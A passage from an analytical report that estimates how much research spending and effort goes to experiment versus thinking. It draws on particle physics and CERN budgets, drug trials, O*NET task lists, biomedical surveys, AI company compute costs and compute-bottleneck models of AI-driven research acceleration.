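| Facility operations | 392.1 | 31.7% | 394.8 | 35.2% |
| Equipment projects | 38.4 | 3.1% | 32.8 | 2.9% |
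| Construction | 374.0 | 30.3% | 410.0 | 36.6% |
| **Total** | **1,235.2** | **100%** | **1,120.5** | **100%** |

Building and running facilities took 65% of the money in 2026. That share would rise to 75% under the 2027 request, mostly because research funding would fall by a third. Spending on facilities would rise by only 4%, so the ten-point increase is a poor measure of how much experimenting physicists would do.

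The budget lines for facilities include a good deal of work that isn't experiment. For ATLAS and CMS, the two largest detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), operations money pays for maintaining the American-built parts and for computing centres that store and reprocess the data. At Fermilab, the main American particle physics laboratory, it covers the accelerators, scientific computing and support for visiting users. Construction costs include engineers' design work, which this report counts as thinking.

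The research lines have the opposite problem. They support experimenters in roles ranging from designing equipment to analysing data and publishing results. The technology line pays for new detectors and accelerator parts as well as computing. Even the theory line funds things other than theory, including student internships and job training for veterans.

The calculation below shows how far these mixtures could move the 65%. It treats all project and construction money as experiment and all theory money as thinking, and varies the rest.

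| Operations money that pays for experiment | Non-theory research money that pays for experiment | Experiment's share of the 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 49% |
| Three-quarters | Half | 73% |
| All | All | 96% |

The first and last rows are deliberately extreme. The true share probably lies well inside them, but nothing in the budget says where.

Misreading a budget label can cause a larger error. In the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the "HEP Research" line came to $861 million in 2026, or 70% of the programme. That line covers everything except construction, including all facility operations and equipment projects. Research alone was 35% of the programme, so counting the whole line as research would double its share.

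The theory line has changed too. The department reported $169 million for theoretical, computational and interdisciplinary research in fiscal 2025, and $44 million for theoretical and interdisciplinary research in 2026. The research line for accelerators and technology, which now includes computing, more than tripled. Most of the apparent drop in theory funding therefore seems to come from moving computing to another line.

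### Paying now for experiments in the 2030s

Construction money pays for experiments that will not start for years. In 2026, most of it ($260 million) went to DUNE, which will send a beam of neutrinos from Fermilab to detectors deep underground in South Dakota. Rameika puts DUNE's total cost at $3.3 billion, with the last parts due to be finished in the mid-2030s. Excavating the caverns accounts for $644 million of that, almost a fifth. Under this report's definition, excavation counts as preparation for an experiment, but its cost does not measure how particle physicists divide their effort in 2026.

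Without construction and equipment projects, operations make up 48% of the total and research 52%. This split is a better guide to the current balance, although it ignores the cost of accelerators and detectors built in earlier years.

Nuclear physics has its own budget of $866 million and spends a larger share of it on facilities than particle physics does. Rameika gives 57% for operations, 20% for construction and 23% for research. Part of the difference may come from who owns the machines. American researchers make up 20–25% of the ATLAS and CMS teams, but the Department of Energy spent only $50 million on operations for those experiments in 2026. CERN pays to run the accelerator itself, so the American budget understates the cost of the experiments that American particle physicists use.

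### CERN's staff and materials

CERN spent 1,398 million Swiss francs in 2025, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Its accounts divide this into personnel (47%) and materials (53%), but since 2023 CERN has recorded the cost of its fellows and graduates, who are mostly early in their careers, under materials. They amounted to 1,194 full-time equivalents in 2025, compared with 2,681 for staff.

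| What counts as people | Million Swiss francs | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel, as published | 650.7 | 47% |
| Adding fellows and graduates | 767.3 | 55% |
| Adding associated members of the personnel as well | 804.0 | 57% |

CERN spends more on people than on materials, but comparing its accounts from before and after 2023 would wrongly suggest that personnel spending fell. None of these shares measures how much effort goes into thinking. The accelerator programme alone employs about 796 full-time equivalent staff, many of whom keep the machines running, while the theory department employs 22.

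CERN spent 11.6 million francs on theory, or 0.8% of its total spending. More than half of that is listed under materials, although theorists need little equipment. Here too, the materials money probably went to people, since the department hosts fellows and received 775 paid short-term visitors during the year.

CERN puts some experimental costs under infrastructure and services, which it labels its non-scientific programme. This heading covers energy and water, including 30 million francs of energy for the LHC and 24 million for the other accelerators. Counting only the scientific headings would leave out the electricity that runs the accelerators.

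CERN's accounts also omit most of the people who use its machines. At the end of 2025, 3,283 doctoral students were working on the LHC experiments, while CERN hosted only 441 doctoral, technical and administrative students. Universities and research agencies in other countries support most of the rest and record their spending on analysis in their own budgets.

### Theorists and experimenters

Theorists make up a much larger share of particle physicists than theory does of particle physics funding. A US government census, reproduced in an older National Academies volume, counted 739 theorists and 1,332 experimenters in 1981, so 36% were theorists, compared with 35% in 1968.

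No recent American count is reliable enough to replace it. In *Particle Physics Demographics*, Mallik, Bagger and colleagues describe their attempts to check a later census. Twenty institutions, including Harvard, had not responded in 2008, and outside checks kept finding errors after the internal checks were complete. After overseeing the data for ten years, the group still could not answer its original questions about how young people enter and leave the field.

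Switzerland offers a smaller but more complete picture. Ruder (2013), in *Swiss Particle Physics Landscape in 2013 (fall)*, lists 435 scientists by institution and rank, from the membership database of the Swiss particle physicists' association. Adding up the institutions gives:

| Rank | Theorists | Experimenters | Theorists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 26 | 36 | 42% |
| Other scientific staff | 55 | 149 | 27% |
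| Doctoral students | 49 | 120 | 29% |
| All | 130 | 305 | 30% |

Experimental groups have more staff and students per professor, so counting only professors would overstate the theorists' share. Ruder left out technical and administrative staff because they were hard to quantify. Including technicians would lower the theorists' share further.

Someone counted here as an experimenter may still spend most of the week at a computer. The National Academies' *Elementary Particle Physics* (2025) warns that experiments last so long that young physicists have fewer chances to design, prototype and build detectors. American academics also tend to value skill in data analysis above skill with instruments. A doctoral student can therefore join an experiment after others have built it, analyse its data and leave before the next upgrade. Two-thirds of the money in particle physics could easily go to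 experiment while physicists in the field spend well under half of their hours on it, though I know of no time-use study that has measured this.

### Long runs and long shutdowns

Accelerators do not run all year. The Department of Energy planned to run Fermilab's accelerators for 2,800 hours in fiscal 2027, about a third of the year. The LHC began a technical stop of about four years in July 2026, while CERN upgrades it to produce more collisions. The department still requested 9% more for American operations at the LHC's ATLAS and CMS experiments in 2027, to maintain the detectors, install upgrades and refurbish computing centres. An "operations" budget can therefore rise in a year when the accelerator produces no data.

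Physicists still have plenty of data to analyse during the stop. ATLAS and CMS submitted 158 papers in 2025, according to CERN, and some of the new results came from data collected before the latest run began in 2022. The stop delays only results that need more collisions than the detectors have already recorded, and faster analysis cannot make up for the missing years of data collection.

### Telescopes and sky surveys

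In astronomy, the Department of Energy helps pay for two large sky surveys through its Cosmic Frontier programme. One uses the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs the visible southern sky every few nights. The other uses DESI, an instrument on a telescope in Arizona that captures light from 5,000 galaxies at once.

| Cosmic Frontier | Fiscal 2025, $ million | Fiscal 2026, $ million | Fiscal 2027 request, $ million |
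|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 47.4 | 43.0 | 19.1 |
| Operations | 56.5 | 52.5 | 55.7 |
| Projects | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Operations and projects, share of total | 56% | 55% | 74% |

These shares describe one agency's programme and do not represent astronomy as a whole. The table excludes contributions from the National Science Foundation, which jointly operates Rubin and owns the telescope that carries DESI. The programme also runs underground dark matter detectors, which are closer to particle physics. Most importantly, the table covers years after Rubin and DESI were built, and the share for facilities would have been much larger during construction.

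The budget headings here also do not cleanly separate experiment from other research work. The operations budget includes processing images and distributing data, and the research budget funds both scientists who design experiments and those who analyse the results.

The timing of results depends more on how long the sky surveys run than on either line of spending. Rubin began a ten-year survey in fiscal 2026, and DESI is planned to run for seven years. Astronomers can get some results before a survey ends, as with DESI's 2025 results on dark energy, which used its first three years of data. But questions that require all ten years of Rubin images will stay open until the mid-2030s, however fast the analysis is.

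### Drug trials by phase

Drug companies test compounds on cells and animals before giving them to people. Phase 1 trials mainly check safety, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials test it in many more patients. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, estimated the cost of each stage from confidential data on 106 drugs at ten companies.

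The companies spent an average of $25 million on each drug that entered phase 1, $59 million on each that entered phase 2 and $255 million on each that entered phase 3, in 2013 dollars. Most drugs fail, so the cost of an approved drug has to include the failures. Only about 12% of the drugs that entered phase 1 would reach approval, which means that each approval required about 8.5 drugs in phase 1. About 5 of these went on to phase 2 and 1.8 to phase 3. Multiplying the number of drugs by the average cost gives the phase costs in the table:

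| Stage | Cost per approved drug, $ million | Share of cost | Average months until the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human testing | 430 | 31% | 31 |
| Phase 1 | 214 | 15% | 20 |
| Phase 2 | 295 | 21% | 30 |
| Phase 3 | 456 | 33% | 31 |
| Regulatory review | — | — | 16 |
| **Total** | **1,395** | **100%** | **128** |

Human trials took 69% of the money and 81 of the 128 months. The 69% overstates what the trials spent on experiment, because it includes desk work, administration and regulatory paperwork. But the 31% spent before human testing also paid for laboratory and animal experiments. The total share spent on experiment could therefore be higher or lower than 69%, and the phase totals are not detailed enough to determine which.

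The data also call for some caution because DiMasi worked at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which is partly funded by drug companies, and outsiders cannot check the confidential figures. However, if the figures were overstated by the same proportion at every stage, the shares would not change.

Universities also run clinical trials, and NCSES asks them to report their spending on phases 1 to 3 as a separate amount. This amount overlaps with their spending by field and, like the company figures, includes administration as well as experiment.

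Phase 1 cost a tenth as much as phase 3 for each drug that entered it, but the time from its start to the next stage was about two-thirds as long. Investors could have earned a return elsewhere during the years of development. When DiMasi and colleagues included this forgone return, at 10.5% a year, the cost of an approved drug rose from $1,395 million to $2,558 million, so the forgone return made up 45% of the larger figure.

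Removing the 31 months before human testing would shorten the average path from 128 months to 97, or by about a quarter. The trials themselves are harder to shorten. A trial that must measure five-year survival will not have a full result until five years after the last patient joins, however quickly the protocol is written.

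## Task lists and expert judgements of what needs physical work

Analysts can use task lists when budgets and time surveys do not separate experiment from other work. They can do this for almost any field without timing anyone, but the result depends on how the tasks are worded and what the analyst is looking for.

### The O\*NET database

The usual source of such lists is the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), a free database funded by the US Department of Labor. Its predecessor, first published in 1939, helped employment offices match people to jobs. According to *Occupational Information Network* (2014), a summary brief on the database, workers rate their own occupation in about three-quarters of cases. The survey team finds them by sampling workplaces and then people there who do the job. Experts, identified with help from professional associations, rate the remaining occupations,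 which are mostly small, new or hard to reach. O\*NET now covers about 900 occupations and lists job postings and AI among its other sources.

Respondents rate the importance of each task from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). According to O\*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*, the website converts the average rating to a scale from 0 to 100 by subtracting 1, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100, so an average of 3 becomes 50.

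A task can be important without taking much time. Following safety rules may be extremely important in a toxicology laboratory but take only a few minutes a day. O\*NET's *Task Ratings*, a downloadable file, also gives the relevance of each task, which is the percentage of workers who consider it part of their job, and its frequency. Frequency is closer to time, but it only records how often people do a task, and a daily task can take five minutes or five hours.

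### Fourteen tasks of medical scientists

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used the database in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They argued in part that AI would take over many ordinary jobs before it could do all of a researcher's job, because most research tasks need more than abstract reasoning. They defined abstract reasoning as purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability, including coding and writing reports. They judged that 6 of O\*NET's 14 tasks for medical scientists needed only abstract reasoning.

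That is 43% of the tasks, or 40% (437 of 1,092 points) when each task is weighted by its importance. The weighting makes little difference because all the importance scores lie between 60 and 92. Neither percentage measures the share of hours spent on these tasks.

The other 57% includes more than physical work, because Erdil and Barnett also ruled out tasks that require coordinating people, interpreting images or keeping track of a long project. For example, they marked "plan and direct studies" as needing more than reasoning, although it needs no bench work. The last column below sorts the same tasks by whether they need hands or instruments. "Depends" means the description could cover work at a bench or at a desk.

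| Task, shortened | Importance | Abstract reasoning alone, per Erdil and Barnett | Hands or instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow safety procedures with toxic materials | 92 | No | Yes |
| Evaluate effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms | 91 | No | Depends |
| Plan and direct studies of disease | 87 | No | No |
| Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | 87 | No | Yes |
| Standardise drug doses and manufacturing procedures | 82 | Yes | No |
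| Develop methods and instruments, and present findings | 78 | No | Depends |
| Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | 78 | Yes | Depends |
| Study health and physiological processes | 77 | No | Depends |
| Write journal articles | 75 | Yes | No |
| Write grant applications | 75 | Yes | No |
| Investigate causes and transmission of disease | 73 | No | Depends |
| Use equipment such as electron microscopes | 70 | No | Yes |
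| Confer on health and safety standards | 67 | Yes | No |
| Advise physicians, educators and others | 60 | Yes | No |

Three tasks, 21% of the list, clearly need hands or instruments. Adding the five doubtful ones raises the share to 57%. Weighted by importance, the shares are 23% and 59%. Investigating how a disease spreads, for example, is doubtful because the task description covers both collecting blood samples and fitting a model to last year's records.

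The share also depends on which tasks are counted. Teaching, conferring on standards and advising other professionals are not research, and excluding them leaves 11 tasks, of which between 3 and 7 (27% to 64%) involve experiment. The tasks also overlap. A scientist who prepares a toxic sample for an electron microscope is doing all three clearly physical tasks at once.

The importance scores also don't show how many people do each task. In O\*NET OnLine's *Medical Scientists, Except Epidemiologists*, the task about drug doses comes ninth, below four tasks with lower scores. This order would make sense if the page lists eight core tasks first, then six supplemental ones. A core task must be relevant to at least 67% of respondents and have an average importance of at least 3. If so, the last six tasks must have failed on relevance, since all 14 meet the importance threshold, and using equipment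 such as electron microscopes was part of the job for fewer than two-thirds of respondents. Erdil and Barnett label three of the eight core tasks (38%) as pure reasoning.

One reason for such differences is that the occupation covers very different jobs. Its sample job titles include clinical laboratory scientist and study director.

The same O\*NET entry includes some answers that are closer to measures of time. Of the medical scientists who responded, 43% said they used their hands on objects, tools or controls continually or almost continually, and 64% said they wore protective equipment every day. About two-thirds said they sat for about half of their working time. These answers suggest that many medical scientists do a good deal of physical work, but they can't be converted into bench hours, because people can sit at a bench and some respondents may have counted a keyboard as a tool.

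### Twelve occupations, sorted by a language model

Erdil and Barnett then extended the exercise to 12 common research occupations, using GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to sort the tasks into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use but no physical presence, and those that need physical presence. From the resulting chart, they concluded that much of research involves physical manipulation and the ability to carry out long projects independently.

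The three groups improve on the labels for medical scientists because they separate physical presence from other obstacles to automation. That distinction should also stay useful longer than the one between reasoning and computer use, which matters less as AI gets better at operating software. A person or machine will still have to prepare tissue samples. But GPT-4.5 worked from the same brief task descriptions, which don't specify how much of "evaluate effects of drugs" is done at a lab bench.

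Many physical tasks also involve reasoning on the spot. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who do laboratory and field work, among them a roboticist who improvised materials to get an experimental rig working at a remote volcano. Nuclear scientists described handling delicate fuel capsules partly by feel. Tasks like these do not fit well in a list that labels each task as either reasoning or physical. Hou and colleagues chose people with hands-on jobs, so the interviews cannot show how common such tasks are.

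Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) later criticised O\*NET's descriptions as too broad for AI research. The closest O\*NET occupation to an AI researcher has 15 tasks, and the first, to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's replacement list has more than 60 tasks. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, so any percentage of tasks calculated from the list would partly reflect that rule.

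### Replies to Erdil and Barnett

Critics mostly disputed the conclusions drawn from the classification rather than the classification itself. Some argued that companies would automate AI research early even if it was no easier than other computer work, because AI researchers are expensive and AI companies know their own field best. This objection is weak for chemistry or medicine, where physical work would still hold automation back. Another critic thought that people expect research to be automated early because it is so valuable, whatever mix of skills it needs.

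One of the two authors answered that valuing technological progress highly does not mean valuing formal R&D highly. Progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and workers outside R&D, which make it possible to run experiments and use the results. This answers the point about economic value but not the one about which jobs companies will automate first.

A further objection was that the article neglected people and AI working together, which affects the task counts. AI could analyse tissue samples that a person has prepared, but O\*NET lists preparing and analysing them as one task, which Erdil and Barnett marked "No". The 43% could therefore understate how much of the job AI can help with. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, also doubts that the effect on a job rises in proportion to the share of its tasks that AI can do. That assumption matters for models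 of faster research.

### One engineer's estimates by field

Researchers can also estimate the balance in their own or other fields directly. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, divided whatever holds back a scientific or engineering problem into five parts. Karthik Duraisamy is an engineer who studies turbulence, and offered the division in 2025 "for the sake of argument". Several of the parts mix experiment with other work:

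| Duraisamy's category | Examples | Does it include experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep intelligence | Theory, an idea for a new catalyst | No |
| Routine labor | Cleaning data, simple code, repeating standard experiments | Partly |
| Experiments and data | Running accelerators, sampling the ocean floor, very large simulations | Mostly |
| Infrastructure and capital | Telescopes, laboratories, supercomputers, factories | Partly |
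| Verification and regulation | Safety certification, peer review | Partly |

Duraisamy attributed "maybe 90%" of the bottleneck in pure mathematics to deep intelligence and routine mathematical labor, and guessed that AI could address perhaps 30% of the bottleneck in commercial aviation. These are one engineer's estimates, not based on a survey or other data, and Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic. The categories are not independent, and their proportions could change once AI removes some obstacles.

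The figure for mathematics is plausible because mathematicians rarely run experiments. The aviation figure is harder to interpret. The other 70% cannot all be experiment, because Duraisamy's list of obstacles includes persuading regulators, building production lines, retraining pilots and replacing whole fleets, as well as prototypes and thousands of hours of physical tests. Much of that comes after the research. Duraisamy thought slow physical steps would also delay work on drugs and materials, but gave no percentage for either.

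### Eight biomedical researchers

A small survey in biomedicine has a firmer basis because its respondents described real projects. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) contacted scientists who had led or coordinated studies in prominent journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. Eight of them said how long one such project took and divided its months among nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication.

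The projects lasted 72 months on average. The researchers spent 73% of that time on the eight tasks that Hebenstreit and colleagues classed as cognitive. Running experiments, the only physical task, took the other 27%, or about 20 months. It was among the three longest tasks, along with data analysis and publication.

These are shares of elapsed time, so they are not comparable with the bench hours the two postdocs logged. "Cognitive" also covers waiting for ethics committees and journals. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite research in which peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours on a round. They also cite an average of 199 days between preprint and publication. Removing 199 days from the 72 months would raise experiment's share only from 27% to about 30%, but the wait may have been longer for papers in such selective journals.

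Two features of the survey could have lowered the figure for experiment. Hebenstreit and colleagues included data collection in their description of data analysis, so some respondents may have counted experimental work there. Respondents also had to divide the project into separate periods, although an experiment can run while someone writes. The survey covered only eight people, all of whom had finished a successful project, so the true average for biomedical research could easily be quite different.

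The survey also asked whether future AI might speed up physical tasks about 25-fold and cognitive tasks about 100-fold. Seven of the eight researchers thought 25-fold was too high for running experiments. All seven who answered about experiment design thought 100-fold was too high for that task, and seven of eight thought it was too high for generating hypotheses.

Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that the bottlenecks in biomedicine are physical, institutional and human, and that reading papers and generating hypotheses rarely limit the pace. One passage supposes that those two tasks take 5% of a project, but only to illustrate the arithmetic. Much of the apparent disagreement with the 73% comes from how tasks are classified. Blekhman treats approvals and peer review as institutional delays, while Hebenstreit and colleagues count them as cognitive work. The difference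 over data analysis is more substantial, because Blekhman lists it among the tasks that AI already helps with and that do not usually limit the pace, but it was one of the three longest tasks in the eight projects.

Institutional delays can shrink without any change in the biology. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. The company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. In a survey of elapsed time, a project that waits the usual months for approval would appear much less "physical" than one at Capable with identical experiments.

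### Larger polls

No large survey seems to have asked scientists across many fields what share of their work needs physical presence. The survey of 637 scientists that Hall reported asked a related question, about bottlenecks. The Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, asked life science professionals where AI projects had brought value. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that 1% chose the wet lab, where people work with chemicals and living material, 13% chose the automation of workflows and experiments, and 54% chose regulatory submissions and reporting. The group ran the poll at a conference of about 300 industry leaders, many of whom may do little laboratory work themselves. The 1% could mean that laboratory work is hard to automate or that few companies have tried, but it does not measure how much of their research happens in the wet lab.

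## AI research, where experiments are computing runs

AI researchers do almost no bench work. To test whether a new training method is better, they write code, start a run on a cluster of chips and wait for the results, which can take hours or months. Technicians build and maintain the data centre, but nobody prepares each run by hand. The useful split in this field is therefore between researchers and research compute (the computing used for trial runs and experiments), and spending is a better measure of it than hours.

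Takeoff models, which forecast how fast AI would advance once AI does much of the research, depend heavily on this field because its results feed back into it. A better algorithm can let the same chips run more or faster AI researchers, who may then find further improvements, whereas a better catalyst does not produce more chemists. Forecasters call this loop a software intelligence explosion if it runs fast enough without new hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes "closing the loop" in this way as the core of the business plan that the AI company Anthropic presented to investors.

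The need for experiments could slow or stop the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Every trial run needs chips and electricity, and a million AI researchers without the computing power to test their ideas might achieve little more than a thousand would.

### What AI companies mean by "training"

AI companies' spending falls into four main groups, and only one of them contains much experiment:

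| Cost | What it includes | Experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | Computing that directly produces released models | Mostly not, since the aim is a product |
| Other R&D compute | Trial runs, artificial training data, models never released, AI agents that help with research | Partly |
| Serving users | Running finished models for customers | No |
| Staff | Pay for everyone, from researchers to sales teams | Hardly any |

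The labels in company accounts don't match these categories. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing costs for 2024 from press reports of documents that investors saw that September. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on "training" and $1.8 billion on serving users. It also reported $1 billion for "research", which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put the full research cost at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute.

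Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at 9.6%, or roughly $0.5 billion. At least $2.5 billion of OpenAI's "training" spending must therefore have gone to something else. The $4.5 billion of R&D compute spending outside the final runs is an upper limit on spending on experiments, because it also covers artificial data and other work.

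Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations performed than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

Some of these runs also take a long time. Epoch AI assumed that the final run for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. Reducing the effort that goes into thinking would not shorten such a run unless it led to more efficient algorithms.

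### Compute and staff at four companies

Epoch AI has also compared computing with other costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table also includes Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, which cover only computing.

| $ million | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 5,000 | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving users | 1,800 | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
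| Staff | — | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | — | in "staff" | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 6,800 | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute as a share of R&D compute plus staff | — | at least 59% | 75% | 72% |

The last row reverses the pattern across American industry, where labor accounted for about 70% of companies' R&D spending in 2023. The gap is probably wider than it looks, because the staff figures include people who do no research. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that deep learning, the method behind these models, is unusually capital-intensive.

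The Anthropic column is the least certain. It rests on press reports of an "optimistic" company projection from December 2025, and Epoch AI counted all of Anthropic's reported training spending as R&D compute. The two MiniMax figures cannot both be right, because Epoch AI gives $142 million of R&D compute for nine months, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months that include them.

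Spending has grown quickly since. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Anthropic made its accounts public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares, and in an amended version in November. R&D World reports that the company spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of the year, more than the large drug makers Merck or Pfizer. An R&D total like this would normally combine researchers' pay with computing.

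Anthropic's third-quarter figures allow a rough estimate of staff spending. Revenue was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The operating loss was 3% of revenue, according to *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (EconoTimes, 2026), so costs came to about $17.5 billion. If all the compute spending counted as a cost in that quarter, it made up about 57% of the total. Subtracting compute and $1.96 billion of charitable donations leaves about $5.5 billion for pay and everything else. Stock awards alone came to $1.07 billion, so staff took between 6% and 31% of costs. The compute figure includes serving users as well as research.

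Very high pay also makes these shares a poor guide to effort. Anthropic's wages cost over $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026).

### One dataset, two opposite results

Spending shares show how companies combine compute and researchers at today's prices. Forecasters also need to know what would happen if AI made researchers abundant while compute stayed fixed, which depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies.

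In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = B × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here K is research compute, L is research labor and B sets the scale. The exponent φ describes whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many people work in parallel. F combines the two inputs:

F(K, L) = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

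The weight on compute is γ. If compute is fixed, adding labor can raise F without limit when σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling when σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that copies of an AI system can replace human researchers, so that better algorithms add to L. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ to exceed 1. But if φ exceeded 1, a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce explosive growth without AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

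To estimate σ, they assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and labor. This gives

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, companies should use about σ% more compute per researcher.

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come partly from financial statements and partly from job advertisements and salary websites. For compute prices, they used the rental cost of the chips that each company probably had. Data on research compute were the hardest to find, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute.

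In the baseline version, compute itself is the input. In the alternative, the input is the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. The table gives their estimates of σ, including several checks on the main result:

| Data or method | Input is compute | Input is frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
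| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The baseline result of 2.58 instead implies that researchers can replace compute quite easily.

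Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the baseline is less robust than that suggests. With different compute prices, σ falls from above 1 to 0.89, and the estimate of 1.49 for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out values below 1.

### Why the choice of input reverses the answer

The results differ because chips became much cheaper while the largest models came to need far more of them. An invented example shows how one history can support both conclusions. Suppose that over ten years:

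- wages double and the price of compute falls to a tenth, so compute becomes 20 times cheaper relative to researchers
- research compute per researcher rises 500-fold
- the largest training run comes to need 1,000 times as much compute.

If compute is the input, a 20-fold change in relative price went with a 500-fold change in quantity, which gives an elasticity of substitution of σ ≈ 2.1. Companies seem to have switched readily to the cheaper input.

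A frontier-scale experiment, however, now costs 100 times as much (1,000 times the compute at a tenth of the price), or 50 times as much relative to wages. Companies run half as many of these experiments per researcher as before, a small reduction for such a large increase in cost, so σ ≈ 0.2.

The data cannot show which input matters. Raw compute is closer to the right measure if trials at a thousandth of full scale reliably predict full-scale results, but researchers need frontier-scale experiments if methods that work in small models often fail in large ones.

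Denain and Wu's later estimates point to another weakness, in the one-third rule. The rule came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that fraction to the training compute of individual models, but the "training" in the report included far more than final runs. Applied to the $0.5 billion for OpenAI's final runs, the rule gives less than $0.2 billion for research. The company's R&D compute outside those runs cost $4.5 billion, more than 25 times the rule's result. Even the $1 billion that OpenAI labelled "research" is about six times that result.

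If this error were the same for every company and year, it would not change either estimate of σ, because it would only alter the constant in the equation. But the ratio probably varied. The rule also keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments fixed, apart from any gain from extrapolating small trials, so the alternative version contains no real information about how that number changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". If training runs grew faster than research compute, the baseline σ is too high and the alternative too low.

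### The argument over a compute ceiling

The economic objection to a software intelligence explosion starts from the same formula. If σ is below 1, adding unlimited AI labor to today's compute speeds up progress only up to a ceiling. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calculated this ceiling as 2^(1/|ρ|), with equal weights on compute and labor. At ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), progress could be at most 2^5 = 32 times as fast as today.

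The weights matter as much as ρ. If companies choose the cheapest mix, compute's weight equals its share of spending on the two inputs. At MiniMax that share was about 75%, though the figure includes spending on final training runs and on staff outside research. The last column shows the ceilings with that weight.

| ρ | σ | Maximum speed-up, compute weight 50% | Maximum speed-up, compute weight 75% |
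|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 4 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 18 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

Epoch AI used a study of American manufacturing, with ρ of about −0.4, to illustrate how quickly compute could become a bottleneck. Davidson thinks such studies are weak evidence about AI research. They usually cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by many powers of ten. They also compare larger and smaller workforces, so they don't measure the effect of smarter or faster workers. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

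Bottlenecks also tend to be weaker over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggested this is because companies reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. A factory might take years to reorganise, but Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

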